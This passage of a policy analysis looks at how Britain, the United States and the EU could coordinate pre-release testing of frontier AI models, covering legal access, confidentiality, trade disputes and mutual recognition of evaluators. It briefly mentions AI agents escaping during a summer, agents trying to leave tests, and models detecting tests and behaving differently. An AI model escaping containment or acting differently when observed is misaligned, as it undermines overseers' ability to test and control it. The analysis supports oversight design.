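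If the AI Office cited a document against a developer, the developer would have a right to see at least a redacted version. But a company cannot easily answer a test result when the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring are all redacted, and a court might well object. A classified American result could help the AI Office decide where to look, but the Office would probably have to repeat the test to prove anything.

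Classification is a smaller obstacle between Britain and the United States, whose intelligence agencies have worked together for decades. AISI's findings also feed into the government's work with national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But Britain is not entitled to receive secret information just because it can protect it, as the September request to developers showed.

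### Confidential information that is not classified

An unclassified test result can still contain a company's secrets. The executive order makes the government's access to covered models subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". American officials might therefore need the developer's permission to send AISI a result, even after declassifying it.

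The EU's confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission can share with the UK and US. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to delete the data it collects once it no longer needs them. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

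AISI says it is not a regulator, and CAISI belongs to a standards agency. Read literally, the article does not clearly allow the Commission to send either of them a confidential finding, even under a confidentiality arrangement. A court could read the article's term "regulatory authorities" more broadly, and AISI once described its work as "a supplementary layer of oversight". But if AISI remains a purely technical body, as the Tony Blair Institute wants, sharing confidential findings with it will be harder. The three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would fit the article's wording much better.

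A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 of the EU AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and giving it confidentially to an authority. Publication can help competitors copy a product, whereas officials who receive the information must protect it by law. Likewise, passing a finding from Brussels to London would not make it public, although another copy would add to the risk of a leak.

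Trade-secret rules protect the developer, so it can remove much of this obstacle by consenting. It can let two institutes exchange findings about its model or send both the same report. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated with the joint British and American tests in 2024. But a developer is least likely to consent when a finding is embarrassing, which is also when another government most needs to know about it.

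### Three triggers

The three systems use different criteria to pick out models, and start work at different times.

| | What brings a model in | Is the threshold public? | Are open models included? | When the process starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes | Yes | Developer's notice within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing it will |
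| US review | Advanced cyber capabilities above the NSA's threshold | No | Reportedly not | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model |
| AISI | AISI's own estimate of the risk | There is no fixed threshold | Yes | When the developer agrees, or on release for an open model |

AISI said in its 2024 statement that it could not test every released model. It chose which models to test by estimating their risk of harmful capabilities, based partly on the computing power used in training and partly on how accessible the model would be. AISI can therefore respond to a surprising model more easily than a regulator bound by a fixed legal threshold can, but developers cannot be sure in advance whether AISI will ask to test their models.

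Suppose a developer wants to sell a closed model in Europe. The model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and it is excellent at planning virology experiments but mediocre at hacking. The EU presumes systemic risk at a third of that computation, so the developer would have to assess and reduce the model's biological risks. The model would not be covered by the American review, because the threshold there concerns only cyber capabilities. CAISI could still test it by agreement, and AISI would probably want to test it too.

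Now suppose that, before any release, the developer retrains the model to be highly skilled at hacking and decides to offer it only to American power companies. The model could now meet the NSA's threshold and enter the US review. But the EU's authority over it would become doubtful, even though it is more dangerous, because the developer no longer plans to put it on the European market.

The dates could also differ. If the power companies received the model on 1 June and customers in Europe received it on 1 September, the US government could start testing it on 2 May. The Commission would expect a notice during training if the developer had planned the European launch from the start. But under the Code of Practice, it might not receive the full report on the model's risks until September, three months after the first companies began using the model.

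Governments can work around many of these mismatches. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, and AISI can choose to test a model that worries another government. The British and American institutes ran their joint tests in 2024 without a common legal trigger.

The secrecy of the American threshold is harder to work around. If the NSA has not designated a model, a foreign official cannot tell whether the model scored too low, fell outside the framework or never reached the government. A missing designation is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe.

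### Protecting a country and regulating a product

The executive order describes its policy as part of an "America First cybersecurity effort" that enhances national security and "our global AI dominance". It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes, but it lists no foreign members. If the main purpose of testing a model is to fix American systems before anyone can attack them, officials have a reason to delay sharing the model even with an ally.

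CAISI's work is broader than the cyber review, but it also has a national purpose. NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers help the US government understand the state of international AI competition. British and European testers have less use for that information, and American officials may be reluctant to share it.

The AI Act treats a frontier model more like a product that could harm the public. The Commission cares about successful cyberattacks, but it also has to consider manipulation, loss of control and harm to fundamental rights. The American cyber threshold provides little evidence about those other risks, so a model below it could still need a full European assessment.

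One of AISI's early experiments shows how differently European and US officials could view the same result. AISI asked a model for career advice for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when told they were less affluent. A European official might see a question of fundamental rights here, but the NSA would learn nothing about hacking. The result could also be politically awkward in Washington, where Trump has issued an order against what he calls "woke AI", as the Center for American Progress notes.

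The three governments do not need the same purpose to exchange evidence about a risk they all care about. Cyber capability is the most obvious candidate, since the AI Act, the American review and AISI all cover it. Their different purposes are a much greater obstacle to accepting one government's overall verdict than to sharing the result of a single hacking test.

### The dispute over Europe's digital rules

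The EU and the United States have argued for years about how Europe regulates and taxes American technology companies. Most of the recent dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors; the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful online content; and national taxes on digital services. None of the threats documented below concerns the AI Act's rules on models.

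In July 2025, a leaked memo from the trade talks suggested that the EU might weaken its enforcement of technology rules in the hope of lower tariffs. Supramundane Agency's *Digital sovereignty can’t be bargained away* (2025) summarises the response of two campaigners, Robin Berjon and Cori Crider, who called this a serious strategic and political error. They cited polls in which strong majorities of Europeans wanted the EU to enforce its digital laws even if doing so upset Trump.

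The pressure increased in the summer of 2026. A day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American technology firms, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). The EU refused to back down and, at least in public, treated its rules as non-negotiable. China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026) also reports this refusal.

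*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks later, American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301, a trade law that lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. After the EU fined Google that month, the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

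By October, the United States had renewed its warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the European Commission softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission passed the message to national governments but declined to comment publicly. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), also citing POLITICO, reports that in late November EU leaders were open to confronting Trump over a digital tax, defence procurement and financing for Ukraine.

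This dispute could affect AI testing in two ways. The Commission might delay a case against OpenAI or Anthropic because a fine could lead to tariffs on steel, and the countries that export the steel would press the Commission to wait. American agencies might refuse to share test results with an authority that could use them to fine American companies. Both could happen even if the United States did not object to the AI Act itself.

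Britain's experience suggests that trade disputes can disrupt cooperation on AI, since wider trade disputes reportedly led Washington to suspend the Tech Prosperity Deal. The US dispute with the EU has so far made European enforcement politically harder but has not prevented it. The Commission sent its first requests for information to AI companies a month after the row over the Google fine. ENISA also obtained access to American models in September.

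### Rules that may not last

Coordination costs money before it produces results. An institute may have to get security clearances for staff, build a secure facility and adapt its tests to a partner's system, and it is less likely to do so if that system could change within a year.

A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. Trump promised during his campaign to revoke President Biden's AI order, and did so after taking office. A partner that designed its testing around Trump's own order, Executive Order 14409, could not be sure that the next president would keep it. The order also depends on available funds.

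The unpublished framework is even harder to plan around. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not even say when companies would start using it. The uncertainty Conner identified about sharing models with foreign governments is a practical problem for AISI, because a developer could promise early access in good faith while the framework forbade it, and AISI would not know.

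The EU's AI Act is more stable but is also under revision. The Digital Omnibus delayed some of its rules. As part of an effort to reduce burdens on companies, a 2026 document from the Council of the EU proposed requiring governments and the Commission to encourage training in AI skills. Partners therefore cannot treat every part of the Act as settled, even though changing it takes public proposals and votes.

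Laws that support information sharing can also expire. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies a legal framework for exchanging information about threats, but Congress has repeatedly let it lapse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the lapses have created uncertainty for the industry groups that depend on the Act. It adds that a plan for a dedicated group to share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure appears to have stalled.

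Supporters of informal arrangements would answer that stable rules can be wrong. NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. Under voluntary agreements, CAISI and AISI can change what they test as soon as models change, without waiting for legislators.

Thurnherr also warns that a strategy may become harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several partners. For example, a treaty that had fixed the token budget of the international network's 2025 cyber exercise would already be out of date.

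This is a good argument for keeping test methods out of legislation, but a weaker one for leaving access informal. The flexibility that lets AISI change a test in a week also let the White House ask developers to cut off AISI's access without amending any agreement. Speed can also depend on preparation. In a review of its first year, the AI Safety Institute argued that a quick international response to growing risks would rely on agreeing in advance which harms mattered and which methods could detect them.

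## Would binding rules cost Britain and the EU access to new models?

Britain could replace AISI's informal access with a legal right, but ministers fear that developers would then keep their newest models out of the country. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared these examinations to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted them to cover open-weight models too.

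### The argument against a British law

Reynolds's argument depends on three claims:

1. If Britain makes independent testing a legal duty, it may lose access to the best models.
2. That loss would outweigh the safety gained, because Britain needs advanced models to deal with the risks they create.
3. No single country can pass an effective law of this kind, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China.

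The University of Surrey points out that Britain has strong AI research but little frontier development of its own. A British law would therefore apply mostly to foreign companies. According to Constantin, Reynolds said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

He seems to have had two different laws in mind. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) describes him as arguing that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. That is true, since Parliament cannot stop a company from training a model in California. But a testing duty could bar companies from selling untested models in Britain, which need not slow anyone's research.

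Liam Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a good answer to the claim that a national law would be powerless, but it doesn't show that developers would accept those terms.

Officials fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. A developer could stop volunteering its unreleased models for testing but keep selling to British customers.

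The government wants common international rules instead, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. But it has also sought powers of its own, proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan, says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. A model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill if an energy company or data centre used the model.

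Ministers could want a power to use selectively and oppose a duty that applies to every release without contradicting themselves. But the clause would give them much of what Reynolds says is too risky to demand. Parliament was due to debate it on 26 October. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks later, so the proposal did not immediately end AISI's access, although a proposal burdens a developer much less than an inspection does.

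### Britain and the EU in 2026

If binding rules led developers to withhold new models, the EU should have had worse access than Britain in 2026, because the EU had the AI Act and Britain had nothing equivalent in force.

Britain had better access in the spring, when AISI had Mythos Preview and the EU did not. The June export controls then cut off British and EU customers equally. By September the EU arguably had better access. ENISA was using GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, weeks after the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers, while the White House's request kept new models from AISI.

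Britain's lack of a binding law did not secure its access, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied an EU agency despite the EU's law. The US government caused the interruptions in June and September, and it treated countries with and without binding rules in much the same way.

These few episodes don't show that a British testing law would be harmless. They involved different kinds of access, since ENISA was mainly a user and AISI a tester, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone. Most importantly, the AI Act doesn't contain the duty that Reynolds rejected, because it requires neither outside testing nor approval before a launch. A company that accepts the AI Act's paperwork might still refuse to let a regulator decide its launch date.

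### The record of 375 releases

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers a much larger sample of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

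The delays rarely affected the best model at the time. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European software companies could use the model through its API as soon as American ones could.

The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found across the two markets. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models. Figueiredo (2026) emphasises in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the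 researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, because Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit. The researchers think the EU had more delays than Britain because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Under a British testing law, too, developers may care less about whether a duty exists than about whether they can tell what it requires. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as asking governments to consider possible delays when they design rules. He doesn't conclude that they should avoid regulating.

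The study can show only so much about the AI Act, because the Act's duties applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them, although the companies delayed no public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026. The comparison with the United States would also miss any model that a company held back everywhere to satisfy European rules. The researchers also had to infer causes from public sources, in which companies have an interest in blaming regulators.

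### Products that companies held back

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. The reasons for such decisions can vary widely, as two of Meta's from 2024 and two of Apple's show.

| Product | Company's reason | Law involved | Delay in the EU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant, 2024 | Ireland's data regulator asked Meta to postpone training on users' posts | GDPR | About nine months after Meta paused the launch | Launched in March 2025 with text features only |
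| Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | Mainly GDPR | No end date | Meta's licence excluded companies based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Opening iPhones to rivals' services could weaken security | Digital Markets Act | About five months after the US launch | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Siri AI, 2026 | Regulators accepted none of Apple's proposals | Digital Markets Act | No date given in June | Planned for Macs and headsets, but not iPhones or iPads |

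The most recent case is Siri AI, which Apple has delayed in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let competing services work with its phones. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blames the delay on the failure of several months of talks about how to launch the assistant "while safely supporting other virtual assistants". Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple gave no timeline for the EU launch.

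Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not brought under the same rules. The obstacle was therefore access to the iPhone and iPad, not the safety of the AI. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that some critics doubt even that explanation and see the announcement as an attempt to pressure the EU. Apple could have been sincere about the security problem and still have hoped that disappointed customers would complain to Brussels.

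None of these companies withheld a product because it had to test a model for dangerous abilities. Data protection law can force a company to train on different data, and the Digital Markets Act can force it to redesign a phone, but a testing duty would require neither. The developer would lose staff time and perhaps weeks of sales, and would risk an unwelcome result. These cases show that companies will make Europeans wait for products, but they are a poor guide to how often a testing law would cause such delays.

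### How much leverage does a large market give?

Byrne's reply depends on developers wanting British customers enough to accept British terms. Advocates of European regulation often make a similar argument about the EU. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a possible future in which Europe uses trade and "the gravitational pull of the world's largest regulatory market" to influence how developers release open models.

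The EU's record gives this some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code of Practice and kept selling in the EU, despite the risk of heavy fines. But a large market isn't guaranteed access. Apple was prepared to launch Siri AI without offering it to iPhone users in the EU, and Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that customers in China would also have to wait.

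Britain has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a fine based on worldwide turnover would be larger relative to a developer's British revenue than to its EU revenue. Suppose a developer earned 4% of its revenue in Britain and 20% in the EU. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal nine months of its British revenue but less than two months of its EU revenue. If Britain copied the EU's penalties, developers would have a much stronger reason to leave Britain than to leave the EU. Britain could avoid this by basing fines on British sales.

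A shortage of computing power would weaken Britain's position further. A developer with more customers than its chips can serve loses little by leaving a market, because it can sell the same computing time elsewhere.

Carrying out a threat to block a sale would also hurt Britain. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so blocking one model could disrupt many industries at once. Developers know this, and might reasonably doubt that ministers would follow through.

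On the other hand, some people in the industry now want governments to act. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to MPs on 30 November. Burnham told Byrne that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought "intervention is needed". He proposed four principles, including independent verification, possibly by experts placed inside the companies. Developers who privately support intervention are less likely to abandon a country for requiring it. But Burnham was talking about "global guardrails", which, unlike a purely British duty, would apply equally to their competitors.

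### Would the loss outweigh the gain in safety?

Reynolds warned of what would happen if Britain "lost access to the frontier models", but Constantin's account includes no estimate of how likely that is. His argument needs one. A testing law is worth having if

B > p × L + D,

where B is the benefit of the extra testing, p is the chance that developers withhold their models, L is the harm if they do, and D is the cost of ordinary delays when they comply.

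GovAI's results suggest that p is low for rules of the kind the EU has, but nobody has measured it for compulsory testing before release. D is easier to estimate. If AISI had 20 business days to test each model and the developer did not postpone its American launch, British customers would get the model up to four weeks after American customers. That is less than half as long as the EU waited for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but there could be a delay like this with every major release.

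L depends on what Britain could use instead. It would still have older models and open ones, which trail the best closed models by some months. That gap would be tolerable for drafting letters but could be serious for cyber defence. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This supports Reynolds's point that Britain needs good models to protect itself, and it also raises B, because early warnings help defenders more when attacks are increasing.

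Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests many models by agreement, so a legal duty on developers to allow testing would add only the models and testing time that they would otherwise refuse.

### When Washington refuses

If a developer withholds a model from Britain because it finds a rule unclear or too slow, ministers can explain the rule, shorten the test or change the penalty. Those steps would not help if the US government had told the developer not to share the model. Ministers would then have to negotiate with the US government or find a model from another country. GovAI's researchers think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

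A testing law could even make an American refusal more harmful to Britain. In September 2026, British customers could buy new models that AISI had not been allowed to test early. If a law had required AISI's approval before sale, those customers would also have had to wait, probably until the US government dropped its request in October. This supports Reynolds's position better than any of the product delays in the EU.

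Byrne's leverage would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so Parliament had no British sales on which to impose terms.

Parliament could write an exception that lets a model go on sale if a foreign government has blocked the test. Customers would keep their access to new models, but AISI would still have to wait for the US government to allow the test.

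## What forms could alignment take?

The UK, US and EU could align in at least seven ways, from using the same questionnaire to signing a treaty. The lighter arrangements can start quickly and leave each of them free to make its own decisions about a model. The heavier ones are more binding, but they need new law and are harder to correct.

| Form | What governments share | Who decides about a model | Law needed | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
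|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting template | Questions and definitions | Each government | None, if voluntary | Reports that nobody can compare | Nobody has to check the answers |
| Shared test methods | Procedures, software, minimum budgets | Each government | None | Scores that differ because of the set-up | No access to models |
| Joint or simultaneous testing | The same model version and, if contracts allow, results | Each government | None, if the developer agrees | Delay | Washington can still object |
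| Reliance | Findings | The government that receives them | Confidentiality arrangements, and sometimes a power to use foreign findings | Repeated work | Different limits on acceptable risk |
| Mutual recognition | Approved evaluators | The evaluator, applying the importing side's rules | A binding agreement, and compulsory tests to recognise | Repeated certification | No agreed pass mark |
| Identical rules | Duties and thresholds | Each government, enforcing its own copy | New laws in all three | Different triggers | Uneven enforcement |
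| Treaty | Binding promises | The parties, perhaps through a joint body | Ratification | Promises that one side can drop overnight | Countries that stay out |

### A common form and common methods

A common template would let a developer describe its model once for all three governments. The G7's reporting framework already does this with broad questions. A template for testers would have to cover the details that affect scores, such as the model version, the token budget and the number of attempts.

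Alignment could also cover developers' judgements. Martino Lena proposes a public list of developers' choices, which would let the AI Office see which companies regularly decide differently from the rest and ask them why. Britain and the United States could use the same list without adopting the AI Act.

Each government would still want to ask some questions of its own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests that developers build safety cases from reusable parts and include the parts that a particular jurisdiction needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part on hacking might go to all three governments, and the part on fundamental rights only to the EU. According to the paper, though, it is hard to turn a broad legal requirement into a claim that someone can check.

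A template can't ensure that a developer answers honestly, but the European Commission can fine developers for misleading answers to a formal request. If a developer sent the same document to the UK and US governments, both governments would benefit from the threat of that fine without passing a law.

Shared methods would be a closer form of alignment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how they could grow out of the international network of institutes. The institutes would agree on the best steps for testing one subject and each apply them at home, which would in effect make those steps a standard. The institutes could also specialise, with one studying models' internal workings and another measuring how much models help people with biology.

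Britain and the EU already have some common ground on human uplift tests, which measure what a model adds to what a person could already do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found these tests in only two places, the EU's Code of Practice and AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations. It found tests of whether people can stop or override a system only in documents from India and the Australian state of New South Wales. After a summer in which AI agents escaped, these tests would be a good subject for a shared method.

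If the institutes specialise and only one tests a given subject, there is no other institute to catch its mistakes. The others could repeat a small sample of its tests, which would take much less time than repeating them all.

### Testing at the same time

Suppose an American review takes 30 days, a British test 21 and an EU test 21, and the developer waits for all three before releasing its model. It waits 72 days if they run one after another, but only 30, the length of the American review, if they all start on the same day.

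The United States, Britain and the EU do not need to start on the same day. If Britain and the EU start *h* days after the United States, the wait is 30 days or *h* + 21 days, whichever is longer.

| When Britain and the EU start | Developer's total wait |
|---|---|
| Same day as the United States | 30 days |
| 9 days later | 30 days |
| 14 days later | 35 days |
| When the American review ends | 51 days |
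| One after the other, once the American review ends | 72 days |

The United States could therefore have the model to itself for nine days without delaying the release. This is relevant to September's dispute, in which the White House wanted to secure American systems before allies received new models. Nine days is enough to find many software flaws and warn the software's owners, though often not enough to fix everything. Each further day of head start would delay the release by a day.

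These figures apply only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose one tester finds a serious problem on day 20, the developer needs a week to fix it, and everyone then needs ten days to repeat the affected tests. The model would be ready on day 37, which is still about half of 72 days. However, some of the first 20 days' work would be wasted, whereas governments testing in sequence might have examined only the repaired version.

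Parallel testing would require several things that the three governments do not have now:

- The developer's consent, since Britain has no right to an unreleased model and the EU's right is doubtful.
- One saved version of the model for all three, with the same safeguards switched off, and prompt notice of any change.
- Enough computing power and staff at the developer to support three teams at once.
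- Secure facilities, and containment that holds when an agent tries to leave a test.
- Contracts that let the testers compare results before publication.
- A written assurance from Washington that developers may share the model.
- A rule for serious findings, including who hears first and whether the other tests stop.

Three testers would create more chances of a leak, but they could run many of their tests remotely, as AISI does, without each holding a copy of the weights. White-box tests would be harder to arrange remotely.

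The AI Office could share the EU's part of the work with other EU bodies. According to Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026), ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also called for international collaboration on testing frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

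### A published route for allied testers

The US could give its assurance by letting allied institutes become trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for these partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria are mainly meant for companies that run critical infrastructure, but NIST could also count testing AI models for an allied government as a qualifying function. AISI or ENISA could then apply.

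This would not need an act of Congress, because the order already lets the government and developers choose partners together. However, partners receive a model only after the government's own period of access. If the American review took its full 30 days, AISI would start on day 30, and the developer would have to wait until day 51 for AISI's results or release the model without them.

British and American banks often run the same software, so AISI's findings could help to protect both. That would be relevant if American officials repeated September's argument that American systems should be secured first. Partner status might give AISI only a defender's version of a model, with some safeguards still on. That would still be better than in September, when AISI had no published rule to cite and nothing to apply for.

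### How medicines and aviation regulators rely on each other

Medicines regulators rely on each other's factory inspections. When a factory in Ireland makes pills for American patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know that the factory is clean, keeps accurate records and controls its production. It can send its own inspectors or read the Irish regulator's report.

The FDA has to judge the foreign regulator's whole system before it relies on such reports. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* calls two systems equivalent if they are "sufficiently comparable" for an inspection report to show whether a factory has met the law, even if their procedures differ. Under the FDA's (1998) rule, an importing authority "may normally endorse" an equivalent authority's reports, so it can still refuse one.

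The US and EU took about 20 years to make this idea work. They signed the annex in 1998, but it stalled during a three-year trial period. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 American and European officials observed each other's audits. A revised annex took effect in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectors of every EU country. The FDA and its European counterparts still decide separately whether to approve a medicine.

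Aviation regulators go further. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's regulator, EASA, relies on its American counterpart, the FAA, for much of the work of checking American aircraft, but examines selected features itself and issues its own approval. This reliance proved dangerous with the Boeing 737 MAX, because the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. EASA's power to make its own decisions provided a safeguard. After the second crash, in March 2019, it grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. It later reviewed the design itself and let the aircraft fly again about ten weeks after the FAA did.

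For AI, reliance could mean that the AI Office reads AISI's results and repeats only the tests it doubts. The medicines example suggests that each body should first observe the other's testing. Observing a few tests would also be easier to agree on than sharing every confidential result, though the developer would have to consent.

An understaffed regulator might come to accept what it received without checking it. The AI Office could reduce that risk by repeating a few randomly chosen tests each year. It would also keep the power to act alone, as EASA did.

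### The 1998 agreement on testing products

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* shows how mutual recognition works in practice. The two parties signed it in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect that December, covering six sectors.

An American company that wants to sell wireless routers in Europe can have them tested by an American laboratory. A US authority first nominates a laboratory it believes can test routers against European rules. Once the European side accepts the nomination, the laboratory tests the router and issues a certificate, which European regulators accept without another test. A European laboratory can certify routers against American rules in the same way.

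The company avoids a second round of testing. A parallel agreement between the European Community and Canada states that recognition does not mean accepting the other party's standards or technical regulations.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Works |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with others) | Works |
| Recreational craft | Went into operation |
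| Electrical safety | Stalled; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Medicines manufacturing | Stalled, then resumed in 2017 after a new agreement |
| Medical devices | Never became fully operational |

The first two sectors had clear technical limits and many competent laboratories. For example, a laboratory can measure a router's radio noise and compare it with the legal maximum. NIST still nominates the American bodies for both sectors.

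Electrical safety also had technical standards, but the US workplace-safety regulator insisted on vetting European laboratories under its own procedures. The European side thought this defeated the purpose of the agreement. Precise tests were not enough, because the regulator would not accept anyone else's judgement of who could run them.

Trust was a similar problem in the negotiations over medical devices. MD+DI, a trade publication for device makers, reported at the time that changes to the wording had worried the FDA's enforcement staff. The agreement then required a period of confidence-building, in which each side studied the other's assessors. The FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* set out how this would work. The FDA, NIST and the European Commission were still writing progress reports on the devices annex in December 2002, four years after the agreement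 took effect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1998 both sides already required many of the tests and had agreed limits to test against. No comparable certificate exists for frontier models. The EU's AI Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, and neither Britain nor the United States requires any tests. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes that other markets should accept models approved under one framework, such as the AI Act. But the Commission doesn't approve general-purpose models before release, so other governments don't yet have an approval to recognise.

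AI tests also lack pass marks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that laws and official frameworks in several jurisdictions call for evaluation without specifying benchmarks, metrics or methods. The survey of 20 jurisdictions similarly found that governments name kinds of test but don't say what score would be unacceptable. A laboratory testing a router under such rules could report its radio noise but not whether it had passed.

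A developer can also change an AI model within weeks of its test, whereas a router stays much the same. Unlike a router, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A certificate for a model would therefore have to name one version, its tools and its safeguards, and would lapse when any of them changed materially.

Factory inspections are a closer comparison, because they examine how a company works rather than a single product. A developer's security against theft, its monitoring of internal agents and its system for reporting incidents change more slowly than its models. One government could inspect these and share its report with the others. But somebody would have to start inspecting, which is harder than agreeing to accept the results.

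### Accrediting independent evaluators

The governments could agree on who is qualified to test models, instead of recognising each other's verdicts on them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes licensed expert bodies that would test a system against stated requirements and publish both favourable and unfavourable findings, with the basis for each.

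The paper proposes that each finding apply to a defined service rather than to a developer or a whole family of models. A model might need an evaluation if it is used to sort job applicants, but not if it is used to draft emails. This makes sense for discrimination or bad advice, but it suits hacking less well, because an attacker may use the model for something no service description mentions. For frontier models, the evaluator would do better to define one version and a range of ways to use it. The paper does allow for verification of a model before release.

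Many of the institutions needed for cross-border recognition already exist. National accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and they belong to two international networks, ILAC and the IAF, whose members check one another's work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that governments should extend these networks to AI. It proposes two certificates, one for how a company manages AI and another for the product. The first would be easier to introduce, since auditors already certify companies' AI management against ISO/IEC 42001.

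*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries' policies, counts membership of either network as a sign that a country can recognise foreign certificates. Britain, the United States and EU countries all have accreditation bodies in these networks, but membership is a very low bar, because a body can belong by accrediting laboratories that test toys or drinking water. To accredit AI testers, it would need people who could tell a good cyber evaluation from a poor one, and AISI, CAISI and the developers compete for the same people.

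An agreed list of evaluators could be useful even before any government requires outside tests. The Code of Practice already expects developers to use qualified independent evaluators, and its criteria concern skill and security, not nationality. If AISI and the AI Office accepted the same list, a developer could hire one evaluator and send the report to both. Britain would have a commercial reason to agree, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the country could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

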